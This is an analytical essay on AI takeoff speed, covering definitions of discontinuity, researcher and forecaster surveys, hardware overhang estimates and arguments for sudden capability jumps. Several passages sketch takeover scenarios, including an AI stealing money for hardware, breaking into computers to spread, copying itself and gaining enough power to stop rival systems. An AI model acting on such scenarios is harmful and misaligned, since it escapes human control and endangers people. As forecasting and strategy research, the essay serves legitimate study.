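If the company's previous AI had instead produced the new system by rapidly improving itself, the AI Impacts figure would still be 14 years, but the MTAIR project would treat the gain as part of an intelligence explosion. If the staff had made the discovery and every rival had remained at 80 percent, all three definitions might apply. If no new system had appeared, but governments had closed every AI laboratory except one and destroyed the others' models, the remaining laboratory would suddenly be far ahead of everyone else, as Rice's definition requires, even though the best AI in the world had not improved.

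Two people can therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a discontinuity. They can also disagree because they apply the same definition to different measures of AI. In MTAIR's example, a language model's accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, which is on trend, but its usefulness jumps.

This could happen, for example, on tasks with many steps. Suppose that a task has 1,000 steps, that the test accuracy applies to each step, and that a single mistake ruins the result. A model with 99 percent accuracy would succeed at about one such task in 23,000, while a model with 99.9 percent accuracy would succeed at more than one in three. On ten-step tasks, they would succeed about 90 and 99 percent of the time, and a user might hardly notice the difference. The contrast is less extreme in practice because human workers and some AI systems correct many of their mistakes.

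For this example, the MTAIR project would want "capability" to mean economically useful capability. But researchers may get no direct evidence of how usefulness grows with computing power until AI is much closer to HLMI. Until then, they have to extrapolate from test scores and hope that the scores are related to usefulness. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* similarly argued that steady improvement on a benchmark does not show where on the graph AI becomes economically or technologically transformative.

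### What the participants think they disagree about

People who have argued about takeoff for years often say that speed is not the main issue. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about months versus years than about whether AGI would be preceded by a "proto-AGI" that was nearly as good in every strategically relevant ability. If it were, people would have some experience with similar systems, and several projects might be close behind the leader. Otherwise, the first AGI would arrive before anyone had seen anything much like it.

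Bensinger uses "AGI" to mean something less than full AGI. He proposed testing whether a system could do technical work as well as an ordinary human engineer in a single complicated field of real science. A system could pass that test and still be unable to do most human work, so his dispute with Christiano may concern a jump that comes before HLMI. His other threshold was whether a system was strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competing AGI. That is close to a decisive strategic advantage, and an AI could reach it before or after surpassing people at every task.

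Christiano's remarks support the view that the main disagreement was not about clock time. He expected months rather than years between AI that is better than people at everything and a "singularity", which few people would call slow. But he doubted that this interval affected strategy. If people had not already solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), he expected them to die before either point.

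Bensinger thought the disagreement with Hanson might be about whether AGI would be a discrete software product invented at a particular time and place. Hanson thought it would not be, and Christiano leaned the same way with less confidence. If they are right, there would be no single launch from which to measure a takeoff.

Other participants do care about time, but between different pairs of events. One commenter on the 2024 post wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that triples research labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete. Another chose the period from when senior government officials realise what is coming to when AI systems are capable of taking over the world, during which governments could take unprecedented action. If officials noticed two years earlier, the takeoff would be two years longer by this measure, with no change in the AI.

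Issa Rice's wiki mentions clock time and trends in economic output as ways to compare takeoff scenarios, but Rice doubts that the real disagreement is about either. Many AI researchers seem to care more about the concentration of power. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They most often worried that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Rice's definition of a discontinuity would cover a hidden lead, which a public benchmark might miss completely.

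Another proposal is to ask whether people can keep pace with AI. A commenter on the 2024 post called this "human-relative" speed, meaning how much faster AI gets smarter than people do. People can use AI, learn from it and share what they learn. If this helps them enough, they might keep up even with a takeoff that is very fast by the clock, and the size of the largest single jumps becomes more important. If it helps them only a little, clock time matters most.

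*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of discussions at a MIRI summer programme in 2019, turns a similar idea into a proposed measure, the amount of useful alignment work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI tools make every computer scientist 100 times as effective, a one-month takeoff leaves time for more than eight years of work at the old rate.

The commenter who raised human-relative speed doubted that alignment would benefit in this way. They thought alignment was extremely hard and saw no reason why progress on it should keep up with AI's growing capabilities. A reply to *Redefining Fast Takeoff* pointed out that nobody knows how much work alignment needs. People can also increase their output enormously in a crisis, as they did in the Second World War, so it would be hard to forecast how much work would get done in a given month. The measure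 is closer to what people care about than months are, but much harder to estimate.

### How far apart forecasters place the thresholds

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, asking about human-level AI in two ways. One version of the question is about HLMI, which the surveys define as machines being better and cheaper than people at every task. The other is about full automation of labour, when for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore aspects of work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

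An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls the question about tasks and the question about occupations "conceptually similar", but respondents gave dates decades apart for the two.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
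|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2022 and 2023 dates for full automation are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The last row is from a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months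 old when published.

The gap in the last column is hard to interpret as the length of a takeoff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, took the 2023 dates at face value and asked whether researchers really expected AI that could do everything better than people to go almost unused for generations, including decades in which it could do AI research better and more cheaply than people. After the 2024 edition, the survey team still could not fully explain the gap, although they thought differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions might contribute.

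Both questions exclude slow adoption, which would otherwise be the obvious explanation, but many respondents may have considered it anyway, particularly when asked about occupations. They may have pictured surgeons, plumbers and priests when they read "every occupation", but a list of problems for a computer to solve when they read "every task". Sarma and colleagues count this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

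Possibly no respondent expected a gap of 56 years. AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains for the 2023 edition. Even if one person had answered both, the difference between their two median dates might not be the gap they expected. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely. In the first, HLMI comes in 2030 and full automation in 2085. In the second, the dates are 2045 and 2046, and in the third, 2090 and 2091. The median dates are 2045 for HLMI and 2085 for full automation, 40 years apart, but the gap is only one year in two of the three futures.

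Neither question refers to full AGI, and a large enough collection of separate machines could satisfy both. The survey's HLMI is also more demanding than the MTAIR version, because it requires every task, including physical ones, while the MTAIR version requires almost all information-processing tasks. The survey dates therefore do not show whether researchers expect a single general system to arrive suddenly, or at all.

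The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about single systems. In late July 2026, its forecasters predicted "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032, about four years later. The weaker question requires one system to pass several tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one includes a harder Turing test and also requires the system to assemble a model car, so part of the four-year gap could be time that forecasters expect robotics to need. Both sets of tests cover far less than every cognitive task a human expert can do.

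The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, found that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. Superforecasters, who have strong general forecasting records, said 2028. For AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, the medians were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so much of the gap between the dates reflects the step from one kind of work to nearly all kinds.

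Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses a lower threshold, AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2034. It also estimates a "diffusion gap", the time until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 50 percent chance that this takes less than ten years. Estimating capability and adoption separately avoids the confusion that may have affected the AI Impacts answers.

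Forecasters who share a definition of AGI may still have different thresholds in mind. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and only 5.9 percent thought superintelligence existed. The sample is small, but someone who believes AGI is already here and someone who expects it in 2031 probably disagree about what counts as "a wide range" of tasks as well as about future progress.

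To forecast the length of a takeoff, a forecaster has to estimate it directly or forecast both thresholds together. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes the second approach, using one model to forecast dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence. AI Impacts asked about the period after HLMI more directly in its 2016 survey of 352 respondents. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. These answers are ten years old, but they suggest that the typical researcher then expected a large acceleration after HLMI, though probably not an immediate one.

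## The argument from spare computing hardware

Human-level AI could lead to a large acceleration almost immediately if enough computers to run many copies of it already existed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software. Owners could switch that hardware from other uses to AI, so many powerful systems would probably exist almost as soon as the first one did. If somebody develops the software while suitable hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be expensive too, and such systems will stay rare.

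### Hardware waiting for software

The argument began as a reply to a forecast by several AI researchers and commentators, including Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff. They had argued that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that software for human-level AI would probably follow within another twenty years, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would follow if the software was harder to develop than the hardware. By a "singularity" they meant roughly an intelligence explosion.

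In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that he and a colleague had found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI in many fields, although faster computers had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. They suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. Ten thousand people working on a problem for one year would therefore probably do no better than a thousand people working on it for ten.

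Suppose that a computer able to run one human-level AI costs $100 million this year, that no project can spend more than that, and that the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready this year, a project can run one AI and must wait two years before the same budget buys enough hardware for two. If the software takes another twenty years, the computer will cost about $98,000 by then, and a project with $100 million will be able to run about a thousand AIs on the first day.

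Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would at first grow only about as fast as hardware improved, while a late one could be very sharp. People who are pessimistic about AI software should therefore expect human-level AI to arrive later and more abruptly. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth. He also thought a late explosion would be more dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared after decades of disappointing results. Developers would have little time to make the AIs docile and strong incentives to neglect safety in order to be first.

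Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described the same possibility as a "computing overhang". If Moore's law continued while the algorithms for general intelligence proved extremely difficult to find, huge amounts of cheap computing power could be available by the time someone found them. AIs could then copy themselves, or people could copy them, until they outnumbered humans, and they might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat this as a separate danger from self-improvement. An overhang would produce a large gain even if no AI improved its own design, but the gain would happen only once.

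Bostrom made a related point in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter on takeoff speed, he thought a project might grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware. He expected something similar with knowledge, because an AI that had just reached human level might read the whole internet and quickly become much better.

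### More copies, faster copies or a larger system

Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would have spare hardware only if the software arrived after the hardware it needed. If hardware was the limit, he expected the first AI to use nearly all the computing power its developers could afford, leaving little for copies. Today's AI systems don't fit this assumption very well, because training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it. A company that uses all its machines to train a model can then run an enormous number of copies on them.

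As an example with round, invented figures, suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its machines then perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the finished model needs 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or a piece of a word), the same machines can produce about 29 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 2.9 million copies of the model at 10 tokens a second each.

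Ten tokens a second is around 450 words a minute, or about three times the speed of ordinary speech. The copies don't need to sleep, so if each did as much in an hour as a human worker, together they would do the work of about 12 million people on 40-hour weeks.

This is an upper limit. Machines usually run a model less efficiently than they train it, long documents take more computing per token, and a difficult problem may require many thousands of tokens of reasoning. The company will also want some of its machines for training the next model. If these losses cut the total to a tenth, 290,000 copies would remain. Even without any losses, the AI population would exceed the human population, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined, only if the world had about 2,800 times the company's hardware or each copy needed correspondingly less computing.

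The company could instead run only 29,000 copies, but faster, at 1,000 tokens a second each. But a language model normally produces tokens one at a time, so adding machines speeds up a single copy only to a point. Faster thinking also would not shorten the test runs that delay AI research. *Superintelligence 6* mentions the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slow processes to limit progress in general.

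Making the system larger is harder. A model ten times the size would need about ten times as many operations per token, so the same machines could still run 290,000 copies of it, but someone would have to train it first. Training it on the same amount of text would take the machines 1,000 days, and training it on ten times as much text would take 27 years. Sandberg's list of what extra hardware might provide included greater intellectual power as well as speed and numbers, but the three are not equally easy to get. For AI of this kind, spare hardware can provide more copies within days but cannot immediately provide a much larger model.

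Having many AIs may also help less than it seems. A reader noted on an annotated copy of Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article that a population of small, independent AIs may not be as good as one large system, much as Yudkowsky argued against Hanson. Sandberg's own explanation for slow software progress raises a similar difficulty. If ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a thousand do in ten, then millions of AI researchers won't speed up research in proportion to their numbers either. The bottleneck that lets spare hardware accumulate would also make that hardware less useful for AI research once it was running AIs. Faster copies would ease part of the bottleneck by reaching insights sooner, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

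### Whether copying can create a jump

AI Impacts doubts that easy copying produces a discontinuity. Nearly every product takes much more effort to make the first time than to make again, and software is an extreme case because copying it doesn't require a factory. If easy copying caused jumps in capability, they would be common. AI Impacts argues that they aren't because a slightly worse product usually existed already and had been widely copied. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good, and people who already have a player feel little urgency to switch.

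The same reasoning applies to the 2.9 million copies. Suppose the company's previous model could do 50 percent of the tasks in an office and the new one can do 55 percent. If both models need the same computing power, the company could already run 2.9 million copies of the old one, and the new one raises their useful output by about a tenth. If the old model could do none of the tasks, useful output goes from nothing to the work of millions of people. In that case, a jump in the software caused the increase, and copying made it much larger.

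AI Impacts accepts that copying can enlarge a jump in this way. If someone developed human-level AI software unexpectedly early, it would be much better than whatever else computers were running, and it might quickly spread to a lot of hardware. But the software would be a discontinuity before anyone copied it.

A more detailed version of the argument compares the computing needed at each stage of development. Searching for a good AI design might take far more computing than training one system, and training far more than running it. By the time the search succeeded, developers would have enough hardware to train many systems and run vast numbers of them. AI Impacts again answers that the new systems would only replace slightly worse ones, but it is less sure here and suspects that it may have missed a stronger form of the argument.

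The answer is weaker if earlier systems need human supervision, because the number of supervisors then limits how many copies a company can use. If one person can supervise ten copies, 2.9 million copies need 290,000 supervisors. A company with 5,000 supervisors can use only 50,000 copies, which leaves the rest of its hardware unused. If a slightly better model needs no supervision, the company can use all 2.9 million copies, or 58 times as many. The amount of useful AI work jumps even though the old model was nearly as good and just as easy to copy. However, the need for supervision would probably decline in stages. If one person could supervise twenty copies, then fifty, then two hundred, much of the spare hardware would come into use before supervision became unnecessary.

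*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* makes a similar point about overhangs in general. In the MTAIR model, spare hardware alone is not enough for a discontinuity, because AI might approach human level slowly and use more of the available computing power along the way. An overhang matters if something else causes a jump, because the new systems can then suddenly use all the spare hardware, which greatly enlarges the effect.

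This leaves room for the late, smooth takeoff that Sandberg found hard to defend. Human-level AI might need a hundred small software improvements, spread over decades, each making AI useful for a few more jobs. Cheap hardware would be running AI in those jobs long before the hundredth improvement. When human-level AI arrived, there would be enough hardware for a huge number of copies, but much of it would already be running systems that were almost as good. Late software would make the takeoff sharp only if its last part was also indispensable.

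Participants in a 2019 online discussion disagreed about whether spare hardware would cause a sudden jump in capability. One argued that any AI that became very capable by exploiting spare hardware would have a slightly earlier and less capable predecessor, perhaps with worse algorithms or less training data, that exploited the same hardware, and that nothing in the overhang itself would create a threshold between the two. Another replied that a predecessor built before the crucial insight couldn't use the hardware effectively, while one built after it would already have made the jump.

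The reply succeeds if half of the insight is useless, but fails if half of it lets an AI make good use of half the available hardware. In the second case, a system can be built with only part of the insight, and the first participant is right. The spare hardware therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement about whether AI research still has a large, indivisible discovery ahead of it.

*Superintelligence 6* raises a related objection to Bostrom. A project that reached human-level AI with very little hardware could easily buy more. But if hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly replace good software, it is surprising that the project had not already bought a lot of it. The objection also applies to reading the internet, which an AI could do long before it was as intelligent as a person. One commenter suggested that less capable systems might be unable to use these resources at all, then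 conceded that one would still have to explain why the ability to use them appeared suddenly, and that the existence of the resources could not explain it.

The same commenter also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware. This would make a large difference to nine people working in a basement, but much less to a government project that already had all the money it could use. Participants in the 2019 discussion also considered an AI that gets hardware by breaking into other people's computers. This could involve a real threshold, because the AI gains nothing until it can break in, and then it can use the captured machines to attack more. The sudden change would come from its hacking ability crossing that threshold, and the spare hardware would determine how far it could spread.

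### When hardware is the last piece

Researchers might instead have suitable software and lack only the computing power to train or run it at sufficient scale. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* says that a jump to human-level AI would then happen only if AI with somewhat less computing power were much less capable. Suppose human-level AI needs a training run of 10²⁷ operations and the largest runs double in size every year. A year before reaching that size, developers will have trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that model can do 90 percent of the work of a human-level one, there is no jump, but if it can do only 20 percent, an ordinary year's growth in hardware causes a large one.

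Some people expect the second outcome because human brains are not enormously larger than those of other apes, yet humans can do vastly more. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware brought such large rewards, developers would already be using very large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability, since they would be unlikely to put off such a cheap improvement. The opportunity would have to appear suddenly, for example through a new algorithm that made much better use of hardware, which would again be a jump in software.

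The MTAIR model does not settle the question. The post describing it suggests that the answer may depend on how people build human-level AI, and that statistical methods may be more likely to gain ability from additional computing power. The model gives each approach a fixed likelihood of a jump, and the post acknowledges that this part needs much more detail.

A developer could also cause a jump by spending far more than anyone had before. If the largest training runs usually double in size every year and a government pays for one a hundred times larger than the last, that run is between six and seven years ahead of schedule. The size of the jump in ability depends on how much the extra computing helps. If ability rises in step with the size of the run, the jump is also under seven years, which is too small for AI Impacts to record, though rival developers would probably notice it.

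It may be hard to say whether hardware or software was the last thing needed for human-level AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that researchers using statistical methods can probably trade one for the other, since a breakthrough reduces the computing power they need. If human-level AI would take 10²⁸ operations with current algorithms, a developer with enough hardware for 10²⁷ could succeed by getting ten times as much hardware, finding algorithms ten times as efficient, or combining smaller gains in both. When both improve steadily, developers don't spend years with enough hardware but one idea missing.

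Even without spare hardware, engineers might soon create some by improving the software. One forum commenter argued that prototype software can always be made more efficient and that past efforts had produced thousandfold improvements. In the example with the $100 million computer, an improvement that large would let the same machine run a thousand AIs instead of one. But the engineers would probably have spent years making the AI's predecessors more efficient, especially if computing power was the main thing they lacked. They might have made many of the easy improvements before human-level AI arrived. If the remaining ones took five years to find, the number of copies would double about every six months. That would be very fast, but slow enough for people to anticipate it.

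### How much hardware better software frees

Computer chess offers a way to measure how much hardware better software can free up. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors running at 120 MHz and 480 chips designed for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that today's version of the chess program Stockfish would reach Deep Blue's level on a single 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

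The programmer hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, and opponents that included slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. hippke imitated slower hardware by limiting the number of positions the program could examine in each game, and did not run the tests on an actual 486. Old speed tests then made it possible to convert positions to millions of instructions per second, and from there to the approximate year when computers of that speed were on sale.

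The newer algorithms were worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress if computers double in speed every year and a half. hippke put the error in the computing estimates at perhaps 20 percent and certainly less than 50 percent, and the dates could be off by up to two years. Neither error would change the conclusion much. The gain in chess is far larger than the factor of two or less that clever algorithms contribute in the view for which hippke cites *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In that view, growth in computing power contributes orders of magnitude.

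With today's chess software, a desktop computer in 1994 could have played at a level that in fact required a supercomputer three years later. In hindsight, this was a hardware overhang, because the hardware was good enough but nobody had the software.

But programmers might not have been able to write the program in 1994, even with the right general ideas. They may have needed faster computers to test thousands of small changes against one another, in which case the modern program depends partly on later hardware. The simulation also kept the amount of memory constant, which hippke admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. A 486 with too little memory would have played worse than predicted from the number of positions it could search.

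The measurement also provides little evidence about how sudden such gains are. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over twenty years is about 26 percent a year, which would be slow enough for developers to use the freed hardware as it became available. Chess programs made a small jump in 2008, but new software contributed only about three years' worth of progress to it. A takeoff of the kind Sandberg feared would require a large part of the hundredfold gain to come from one discovery.

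hippke expects future algorithms to make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware, by analogy with the chess result. Applied to the company with 2.9 million copies, that would mean at least 290 million. The analogy is uncertain, and hippke wanted to see the test repeated on problems other than chess. Chess programs based on neural networks adapted less well to slow hardware than traditional ones did, and language models are neural networks.

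A new algorithm may reduce the computing needed to train a language model to a certain level of ability, the computing needed to run it, or both. Suppose a new training method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the operations but leaves the size of the model unchanged. The company can train the model in 10 days instead of 100, but it can still run only 2.9 million copies afterwards. If a method instead achieved the same ability in a model a tenth the size, the company could run 29 million copies. An estimate of progress in training efficiency therefore doesn't directly predict the number of copies, and the chess measurement covers only the computing needed to run a finished program.

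### Other overhangs, and what happens in a pause

People now use "overhang" for several situations that can occur separately. Sandberg and Bostrom meant hardware that accumulates while the software is missing. The term can also mean the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the smaller amount needed to run it, which makes it possible to run millions of copies even if the software and hardware arrive together. This gap would matter most after a jump in ability, because nobody would have the new ability until the training run ended, and then anyone with the finished model and enough machines could use it on a large scale.

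Others use "overhang" to mean the additional computing power that AI companies could use if they chose to. In April 2023, one forum writer estimated that a language model's final training run cost around $40 million, while the largest technology companies were worth about $1 trillion each. The writer expected this kind of overhang to shrink as companies spent more. Another participant doubted that willingness to pay was the only obstacle to much larger training runs. A company that decides to spend 25 times as much still has to obtain the chips, house and power them, and get them to work together. Money that could buy hardware is therefore a weaker kind of overhang than hardware already installed in a data centre.

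The word also appears in arguments about whether governments or companies should pause AI development. Suppose that the computing power available for the largest training runs doubles every year, and that governments ban any increase in the size of those runs for three years while chip production continues as before. When the ban ends, a developer can train a model with eight times as much computing power as the last one. If researchers have also doubled the efficiency of their algorithms every year, the new run has 64 times the effective computing power of the old one. Opponents of a pause fear that it would produce one large jump in place of several smaller steps, which would have given people a chance to discover the faults of the models in between.

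The supply of chips would probably not grow at the same rate, however. Chip makers expand because they expect customers, and a ban on larger training runs would remove one reason to buy chips, though companies could still buy them to run existing models, which may be the main reason. Researchers might also improve their algorithms more slowly if they could not test them at full scale. The 64-fold increase therefore assumes that the pause has almost no effect on chip supply or algorithmic progress.

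Even with the full increase, the model trained after the pause would probably be no better than the one developers would have had by then without a pause. Under AI Impacts' method, this counts as catching up with the trend, not as a discontinuity. Safety researchers would have had three more years to prepare but fewer new models to study, so whether the pause helped them would depend on how much they could learn from weaker models. Governments could make the jump after the pause smaller by raising the limit gradually, for instance by allowing training runs to double in size every four months. Developers would then take a year to use the eightfold increase in hardware, producing new models to examine along the way.

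A pause could instead cover hardware. Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution against a late breakthrough, but wondered who would want to do that. Bostrom's book gives some reasons for slowing hardware progress. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later post from the same reading group, faster progress would bring machine intelligence sooner and probably leave a larger overhang when it came. Developers could also rely more on brute force, so they would need less understanding of what they were building.

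Sandberg also considered doing the opposite, removing the software obstacles early, while hardware was still scarce. He thought this would be very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. He suggested working harder on brain emulation instead, where he thought hardware was more likely to be the limit. Even that could leave an overhang if the necessary neuroscience arrived late.

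Developing AI quickly to use up spare hardware might also leave the world with more hardware a few years later. Useful AI increases demand for chips, and *Superintelligence 6* reports Bostrom's view that this demand could raise prices and lead the industry to install new capacity quickly. The strategy helps only if AI uses up computing power faster than the demand for AI adds to it.

Short pauses provide little evidence about any of this. If available computing power doubles every year, a two-week pause leaves a developer with under 3 percent more of it than before, or the equivalent of 5 to 6 percent more if algorithms improve at the same rate. Ordinary differences between one model and the next would hide an effect that small. If only one company pauses, its rivals keep releasing models, so the world still sees most of the intermediate steps. To test what opponents of a pause fear, most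 leading developers would have to stop for a year or more while chip production continued, and researchers would then have to compare the first new models with the earlier trend.

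## Arguments for a sudden jump in capability

Spare hardware can enlarge a jump in AI capability, but something else, usually software, has to cause it. People who expect a sudden jump in software give different reasons. Some think intelligence rests on a few deep insights, the last of which researchers have yet to find. Others expect the final piece to be small but indispensable. Still others expect steady technical progress to become useful all at once. AI Impacts reviewed these and several other arguments and found none strong enough to raise the chance of a large discontinuity much above the low rate for technology in general, though it considers the question open.

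### A simple core of intelligence

In the simple-core argument, intelligence is like an invention that is both simple and very valuable, so people may find it in a few steps, each of which should bring a large gain. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, collects evidence on both sides, including the size of the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so a computer could store it in about 750 megabytes. That is an upper limit on how much of the brain's design comes from genes rather than learning. The true figure must be much smaller, because most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

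But a design as short as 750 megabytes could contain one great insight or hundreds of small tricks, and the number of ideas matters more to the argument than the design's length.

Hanson extends his point about Engelbart's tools to innovation in general, where he thinks the vast majority of progress comes from small gains. He accepts that if one or two unexpected insights could produce a very general AI, far more capable than anything before it, a small team might find them and stay ahead for some time. He would need to see data from many software projects showing that the gains in some class of AI programs came in unusually large lumps to be persuaded that AI is like this.

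AI Impacts also notes that few of the many simple inventions society has made caused discontinuities. The argument that AI capability could jump because intelligence is simple would be compelling if intelligence were exceptionally simple even compared with other inventions, and if simple inventions often caused jumps that historical research had missed.

The core must also still be undiscovered. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind today's AI, may already be the core, in which case only refinement and more hardware remain. Even a new discovery might not cause a jump if using it at first took more computing power than anyone could afford.

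### A missing gear

*Missing gear for intelligence*, another page on Rice's wiki, describes the possibility that an AI system would do little of value until one final piece was added, as an engine missing one small gear may produce no power at all. That piece might be a minor change to an otherwise complete design and would not need to be a great discovery.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation. A project that was 99 percent complete would presumably have far less than 99 percent of a finished emulation's abilities. A team might map every nerve cell in a brain but get one number wrong in its model of how the cells respond, so that the simulation produced only noise. Correcting the number might take an afternoon. The team could find many of its mistakes by first emulating simpler brains, perhaps a fly's and then a mouse's. This would give outsiders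 some warning, even though an emulated mouse could do very little economically useful work.

The simple-core and missing-gear arguments have different consequences for rival projects. A team that makes a deep discovery may stay ahead because its rivals don't know what to look for. If only a small gear is missing, several teams may have everything else, and the winner may finish just days before the others. Such a short lead would matter only if the finished system could improve or spread very quickly.

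Yudkowsky's writings can be read as saying that a sudden jump needs a great discovery at the end, or that it doesn't. Rice quotes him saying that an AI could turn a seven-day lead into one large enough to shut down its competitors, which doesn't require such a discovery. Yudkowsky has also written that removing a few gears with 2 percent of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2 percent. His example was children who grow up without human contact, and so without the culture that other people's thinking depends on. But in the same passage he distinguishes this shallow "software" from the harder secrets of how brains compute. Elsewhere he says intelligence is mostly architecture, and architecture is mostly deep insights.

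In a 2021 debate with Christiano about takeoff, Yudkowsky said that the Go program AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance despite containing very little innovation relative to earlier AI. That sounds like a "missing gear", a small part whose addition causes a jump in capability, although Rice wonders whether Yudkowsky would count AlphaGo as a big insight. Yudkowsky could consistently believe in both big insights and a missing gear, since AI might need several deep insights and then one small part.

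The programmer Wei Dai offered some evidence that small changes matter. The brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have had much the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, so moving an AI from the professor's level to von Neumann's might take only a few design tweaks. However, the professor's brain already works very well, so the comparison suggests that tuning can make a good system exceptional, not that it can make a useless system good.

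The best reply to the missing-gear argument is that engineers try to make every version of a product useful. Christiano argued that if the ability to learn anything is extremely valuable, developers will accept high costs and low speed to get a crude form of it early. This reply works poorly for whole brain emulation, where a crude version may do nothing, and better for methods that give partial results. The missing-gear argument would therefore be stronger if the leading approach to AI produced little of value until it was complete, but language models have been useful while still incomplete.

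### From apes to people

Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently by evolutionary standards, and their brains have much the same structure, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. If a few changes to an ape's brain made such a large difference in capability, a few changes to an AI might cause a similar jump.

Christiano and AI Impacts reply that evolution selected for surviving, reproducing and getting along with others, not for the things people now excel at. By that standard, it is unclear that early humans were far ahead of other apes. Skill at physics or engineering was a side effect, and side effects can change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, do aim at useful ability. AI Impacts thinks that if evolution had done so too, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less capable. Much of human success may also come from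 language and shared knowledge, which let groups accumulate discoveries, rather than from a leap in individual intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered that the example of human evolution is still evidence about which designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. Brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear plants. So a small addition to something designed for an ape's life can make it capable of an enormous range of unrelated tasks, whatever evolution was selecting for. He thought Christiano had given reasons why AI might follow a different path but hadn't shown that it would.

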